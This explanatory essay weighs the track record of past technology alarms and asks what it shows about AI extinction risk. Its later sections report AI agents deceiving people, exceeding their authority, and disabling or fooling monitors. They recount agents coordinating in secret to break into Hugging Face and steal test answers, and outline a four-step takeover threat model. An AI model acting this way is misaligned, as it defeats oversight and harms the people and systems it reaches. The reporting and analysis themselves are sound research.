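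3. Allow "averted" and "undecided" as verdicts, so that nobody has to count an untested warning as a failure.
4. Calculate the rate in several reasonable ways and publish all the results.

Fifteen well-known alarms show how much these choices matter. All are at least 15 years old, so evidence has had time to accumulate. But they are not a random sample, and many are famous because they are hard to judge, so they cannot show how often alarms in general are right.

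| Alarm | Right | False | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Some very small particles are toxic | The products of 2003 might consume the planet | An omnivorous replicator would do immense damage |
| Pesticides | Harm to birds of prey; resistant insects | An epidemic of cancer | – |
| Cranberries, 1959 | – | Cancer from weedkiller on the fruit | – |
| Alar | – | – | A serious cancer risk to children |
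| Power lines | – | – | Childhood leukaemia |
| Mobile phones | – | An epidemic of brain cancer | Small or very slow effects |
| Ozone depletion | Much stronger ultraviolet radiation (averted) | – | – |
| Acid rain | Damage to sensitive lakes; forest death under very heavy pollution | The rapid death of West German forests | – |
| Y2K bug | Errors in business software | Widespread failure of embedded chips | Cascading failure if banks and power companies had made no repairs |
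| Swine flu, 1976 | – | A pandemic | – |
| Mad cow disease | Deaths from infected beef | The loss of a generation | – |
| Swine flu, 2009 | A global pandemic | Deaths on the scale of 1918 | – |
| GM crops | Resistant weeds and insects | Illness from the GM food on sale | – |
| Nuclear power | Severe accidents likelier than officials thought | – | – |
| Machines and jobs | Lost work or pay for particular workers | No new private-sector jobs after 1964 | Wages held back for decades by machines |

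Of these 29 claims, 11 were right, one described a harm that people averted, 11 were false and six are undecided. The share that was right depends on how someone counts them:

| Way of counting | Share right |
|---|---|
| Settled claims, with the averted harm as right | 12 of 23 (52%) |
| Settled claims, with the averted harm as false | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| All claims, with undecided ones as false | 12 of 29 (41%) |
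| All claims, with undecided ones as right | 18 of 29 (62%) |
| Only settled claims about illness or death | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Whole alarms, right if at least one claim held | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Whole alarms, right only if every claim held | 2 of 15 (13%) |

Whether we count claims or whole alarms makes the biggest difference. Two people who agree on every verdict could still report different rates, one saying that two-thirds of the alarms were right and the other that about one in eight was. This sample has only one averted harm, so it barely changes the result, but averted harms would matter much more in a sample with many successful precautions.

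Researchers can also inflate a score by splitting an alarm into more claims. For example, they could count acid rain's damage to lakes, streams, soils and mountain spruce as four correct warnings. They should therefore also decide in advance what makes two claims separate, such as a different mechanism or different victims. Even then, the result can depend on which alarms they include. Adding the early warnings about leaded petrol would raise the share that was right, while adding the vaccine scare of 1998 would lower it.

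## What the record does and does not say about AI risk

Only one of the 23 settled claims in that sample of alarms was about the end of the world. That claim, that the nanotechnology of 2003 might consume the planet, was false. People who dismiss the danger from AI usually have in mind failed predictions of the end of civilisation like this one.

### The argument from past panics

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, calls AI the "latest in a series of panics" in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. Lewis's examples include a 1964 article that announced an age of famine, and claims in the early 1970s that the Earth, which now has more than eight billion people, could not sustain four billion.

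Another of Lewis's examples is much weaker. Someone predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and Lewis answers that COVID-19 killed seven million. That figure counts only confirmed deaths, the same mistake that critics of the response to the 2009 flu made. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was at least close. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war was a real threat to human existence, which implies that a danger can be real even if the disaster never happens.

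Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, but argues that the public has wanted stories of technological doom since the First World War, so they spread even when the evidence is poor. In this account, serious thinkers first argue, often correctly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then claim, on much weaker grounds, that it could go that far within a decade or two. Journalists and film-makers drop the caveats, and people lose interest after 20 or 30 years.

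This is a good reason to ignore how popular a warning is, but it doesn't make the warning false. Landau-Taylor also counts some averted harms as false alarms. Industrial pollution is on the essay's list of apocalypses that never came, even though Landau-Taylor explains that wealthy countries made industry clean up.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast on how earlier technologies spread, rather than on past panics. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also expect people to stay in control of AI.

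Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks such as research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

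This view does not assume that AI is weak, so news of a more capable model does not refute it. But slow organisations can hold back only the uses of AI that need their cooperation, which weakens the view. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and this did not depend on anyone adopting them.

### What examples can prove

A single false alarm shows that false alarms happen, but not how often. Someone who searches 200 old alarms for a foolish one will find it whether 10% or 90% of them were foolish. To draw a conclusion about AI from past alarms, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody has made a fair count.

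People who fear AI also argue from single examples. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading about it. This shows that an expert can be wrong to call something impossible, but it doesn't show that a superintelligent machine can be built.

Many of the old panics were about harms smaller than the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors thought that railway travel might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires because the wires had killed people. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer comparison with AI. Before it started in 2008, a few people went to court to stop it because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly judged it safe.

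AI researchers disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for their work on AI, has compared such fears to old fears about coffee.

The blogger algon33 replies in *The doomers were right* that even the old warnings about coffee were partly correct. Rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people memorise less. algon33 thinks the benefits were worth these losses, but adds that those who gave the warnings might not have agreed.

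Some of these examples are only assertions, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. But the history of the handloom weavers supports the general point. Warnings that some people will lose their jobs or skills because of AI could prove right even if society gains overall and nobody dies. Later benefits could not make up for extinction, however, because nobody would be alive to enjoy them.

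### Choosing the cases to compare with AI

The base rate for AI depends on the reference class, and people disagree about what sort of thing AI is. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain that ideas from 1990s science fiction still shape the debate. They compare AI with bureaucracy rather than an independent mind. Others compare AI with the arrival of a more capable species.

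| Past cases | What happened | How AI might differ |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 alarms counted earlier | About half of the settled claims were right | Only one settled claim was about the end of the world |
| Predictions that a technology would soon end civilisation | None has come true | Nobody could have recorded a correct prediction of extinction |
| Electricity and the internet | Large changes over decades, with people in control | Neither could make plans or act on them |
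| Bureaucracies | They gained great power over people's lives | Their officials are human |
| Humans meeting less capable species | Many of those species died out | Those species did not design or train humans |

Each of these classes leaves out something important about AI, and none is the correct one. The failed apocalypses give the lowest rate of true predictions, but that rate is uncertain. Landau-Taylor describes about a dozen. If 22% of such predictions were true, a dozen independent ones would still all fail about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so a dozen failures can rule out only rates above about 22%. The true rate may be far lower, but a dozen cases are too few to establish that. Several of the predictions are also unsettled, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still happen.

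### Why no extinction warning can have come true

If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Suppose there are 1,000 planets, and people on each receive ten warnings of extinction. On 500 planets, all the dangers are imaginary. On the other 500, each danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so only about 174 of those planets survive all ten (500 × 0.9¹⁰). Historians on every surviving planet, safe or dangerous, will find the same record of ten warnings and no extinctions.

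The absence of extinctions from the record therefore doesn't prove that extinction warnings are always wrong. It isn't a sign of hidden danger either, because the record would look the same if there had never been any danger.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn something from their own survival. In the example, 74% of the surviving planets are safe, which might reassure someone who began by thinking that their planet had a 50% chance of being safe. Some philosophers object that nobody could have observed their own failure to survive.

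People survive smaller disasters and can judge whether part of a warning was right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers destroyed whole city centres, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor includes this among the failed apocalypses, though someone who judged the claims separately would call the warning partly right.

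### Expertise and self-interest

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people who build it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Neither man fits Mazur's most reliable type of source, scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution. Both have seen more of the evidence than almost anyone else, but their companies sell AI.

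It is unclear whether AI executives gain or lose by warning of AI's risks. Lewis thinks companies use talk of doom to get attention, and strict rules might also keep out smaller rivals. President Donald Trump mocked the executives by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If the rules would cost them that much, that is a reason to believe they are sincere. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, also has an interest, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need.

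In earlier cases, companies more often downplayed or ignored risks than exaggerated them. The lead industry paid for decades of reassuring research, and the owner of the Fukushima plant did not act on its own tsunami calculation. Companies have so rarely warned the public about their main product that past cases give no useful estimate of how often such warnings prove correct.

Sincere people can still be wrong, so outsiders need to see the evidence. Until they do, they can look at what a company gives up as a sign of its sincerity. A company that withholds a finished product loses money at once, whereas one that calls for everyone to slow down loses little unless the call succeeds.

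### No agreed mechanism and no known repair

Engineers could test for the Y2K bug in advance and knew how to repair it, but nobody can test the whole claim that AI might kill everyone, and experts disagree on how it would happen.

One common version of the argument has four steps: developers build systems capable of enormous harm, some of those systems pursue aims that conflict with people's, people fail to notice or stop them in time, and the result is the death of nearly everyone rather than limited damage. If someone gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. At 80% for each step it is 41%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore lead to very different conclusions. The calculation also leaves out any other routes to disaster.

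There is already evidence about the second step. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. But METR wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that it was not aware of any agent taking extreme action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. An agent that cheats on a task is a problem, but much less dangerous than one that tries to take and keep control.

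The same report gives mixed evidence about the third step. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them. The most important difference from Y2K is that nobody yet has a fix that is known to work if AI proves as dangerous as some experts fear. Programmers would have known how to fix the date bug even if it had been worse than expected.

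### What a small chance justifies

The cost-loss rule can justify acting against an unlikely harm if the loss would be large enough. Suppose economists value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, so that losing them all would cost $8,000 trillion. An $80 billion precaution that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction would then be worth its price if that risk was above one in 10,000. Someone who thought the sceptics were almost certainly right, and put the risk at one in 1,000, should still support it.

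But the rule alone would also justify absurd precautions, and it can depend on probabilities too small for anyone to judge by intuition. Assuming that abandoning the Large Hadron Collider would have wasted $8 billion, the same figures would favour abandoning it if it had more than a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth. They would also favour paying a stranger $1 million to perform a ritual against the end of the world if the ritual had more than a one in eight billion chance of preventing it.

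Physicists answered the fear of black holes with evidence rather than guessing at a probability. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the stars with more energy than the collider's for billions of years. The rule is useful only when there is evidence like this for the probability, or at least for a range. Evidence that AI agents already deceive people makes the AI warning much more credible than the stranger's ritual, but it doesn't establish a numerical probability.

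A precaution can also create its own danger. If the chance of extinction is one in 10,000, a precaution that removes a tenth of it lowers the chance by one in 100,000. If that precaution also had a one in 100,000 chance of causing an equal disaster, for example by leaving AI in the hands of a more reckless government, it would not reduce the overall risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related argument that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

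Cheap measures with few side effects, such as independent testing and reporting of dangerous incidents, are therefore easier to justify than a long global ban. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may reasonably reply that these measures would reduce the risk too little.

### AI's own alarms

Critics also accuse people who worry about AI of having already raised false alarms. Most of their examples treat calls for caution as predictions of harm, but people can call for caution without predicting that harm will happen.

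In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam, fake news and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The concern was largely a false alarm for GPT-2, though people have since used more capable models in these ways. OpenAI had not warned that GPT-2 might end the world, and its precaution delayed the full release by only nine months.

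In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. This does not refute the letter, which did not date a catastrophe or say that the next model would cause one. Its claim that not even developers could reliably control their systems has held up. But the lack of a date also protected the letter from being proved wrong, which is Landau-Taylor's complaint about careful forecasters in general.

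Events in 2026 provide better evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that about 700 agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

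The attack vindicated warnings that agents might cooperate to break into other people's systems without being told to. OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Cheating on a test is very different from seeking power over people, so the attack did not vindicate the warning of extinction.

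In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The cancellation may have averted some harm, but the public will not be able to tell whether it did. The tests are evidence that the model was less trustworthy than OpenAI wanted, but they don't show that releasing it would have been a disaster.

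President Trump's changing statements about AI risk are not evidence about the danger. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and suggested that the people asking for limits on AI had also warned about climate change. That example works against his argument, because the world has warmed much as climate scientists predicted. Two weeks later he and the heads of AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews (AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). In November he told an interviewer that the risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026)).

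| Warning | What it asked for | What it predicted | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Release in stages | People might misuse the model | Little misuse of GPT-2 appeared |
| Open letter, 2023 | A six-month pause | No dated disaster | No prediction to score |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower development | In 6–12 months, a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet | Due between March and September 2027 |
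| Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026 | – | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Not yet due |

Sinha (2026), the source for Coxon's warning, observes in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since the 2023 letter. Most of these waves repeat the same warning, whose date has not arrived, though people may come to count each wave as another failed alarm. The warning will look much weaker if that date passes and forecasters just choose a later one.

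### Dependence on infrastructure

Loeb thinks that people who compare AI with Y2K usually take the wrong lesson from it. Y2K showed how much people had come to depend on computers they never saw, though it cannot show whether AI will end the world. Even someone who had never used a computer relied on the ones that ran banks and power stations. In a 1998 directive on protecting critical infrastructure, President Bill Clinton warned that automated and connected systems were creating new vulnerabilities. Loeb sees the same dependence developing as banks, telephone networks and oil companies adopt AI, and asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards will cause trouble in 30 years.

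The historical evidence supports this warning better than it supports any forecast of apocalypse, because the two-digit year also once looked like a harmless standard. AI could add to the problem if many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. About ten will fail in a typical year, and the others can help. If all of them use one model with the same 1% chance, none will fail in most years, but about one year in 100 they will all fail together.

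Y2K also gives some reason for calm, since supply chains turned out to have more ways around a breakdown than people expected. Loeb's concern adds to the fear of losing control of AI, because hostile or uncontrolled agents could do much more damage in a country whose banks and power stations could not run without them.

### What to record now

If AI causes no disaster by 2040, some people will say the danger was imaginary and others will say precautions averted it. Unless someone keeps better records, they will have the same argument people still have about Y2K.

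Forecasters on both sides could start by giving probabilities and dates. Suppose one gives a 50% chance that an event will happen by 2030, another gives 5%, and an observer trusts them equally. The observer should then put 91% of that trust in the first forecaster if the event happens, and 34% if it doesn't. A single event that fails to happen would therefore not settle which forecaster to trust, but a series of such forecasts could.

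The forecasts need to cover events that people would survive. Examples include the first known case of an agent taking extreme action to gain lasting power outside a test, or a swarm of agents shutting down a large part of the internet. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, at least gives dates that people can check. When it was published, its single most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, but its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032.

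A warning's conditions matter as much as its dates. Amodei warned of damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars "without the necessary guardrails". If the damage does not come, anyone judging the warning will need to know which guardrails Amodei meant, which he could list now, and whether anyone adopted them.

Sceptics could say what evidence would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models improve. Kapoor's group could say in advance how many papers expert reviewers would have to accept before the group gave up its view. Lewis names no evidence that would count against the essay's argument.

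These tests are urgent because the old ones are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Companies hold most of the other evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers. The logs should also record how closely people monitored the agents and how many tasks the agents performed, since ten incidents in a million tasks are less worrying than ten in a thousand.

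AI allows a kind of comparison that historians of acid rain could not make, because developers can keep copies of their models. OpenAI could let outside researchers run GPT-6.1 Astra in isolation, with and without the safeguards it uses on other models, and record how often each version exceeded its authority. The test could not reproduce everything that millions of users would have done with the model, but it would provide some evidence of what the cancellation prevented, and researchers could collect it before the larger argument was settled.
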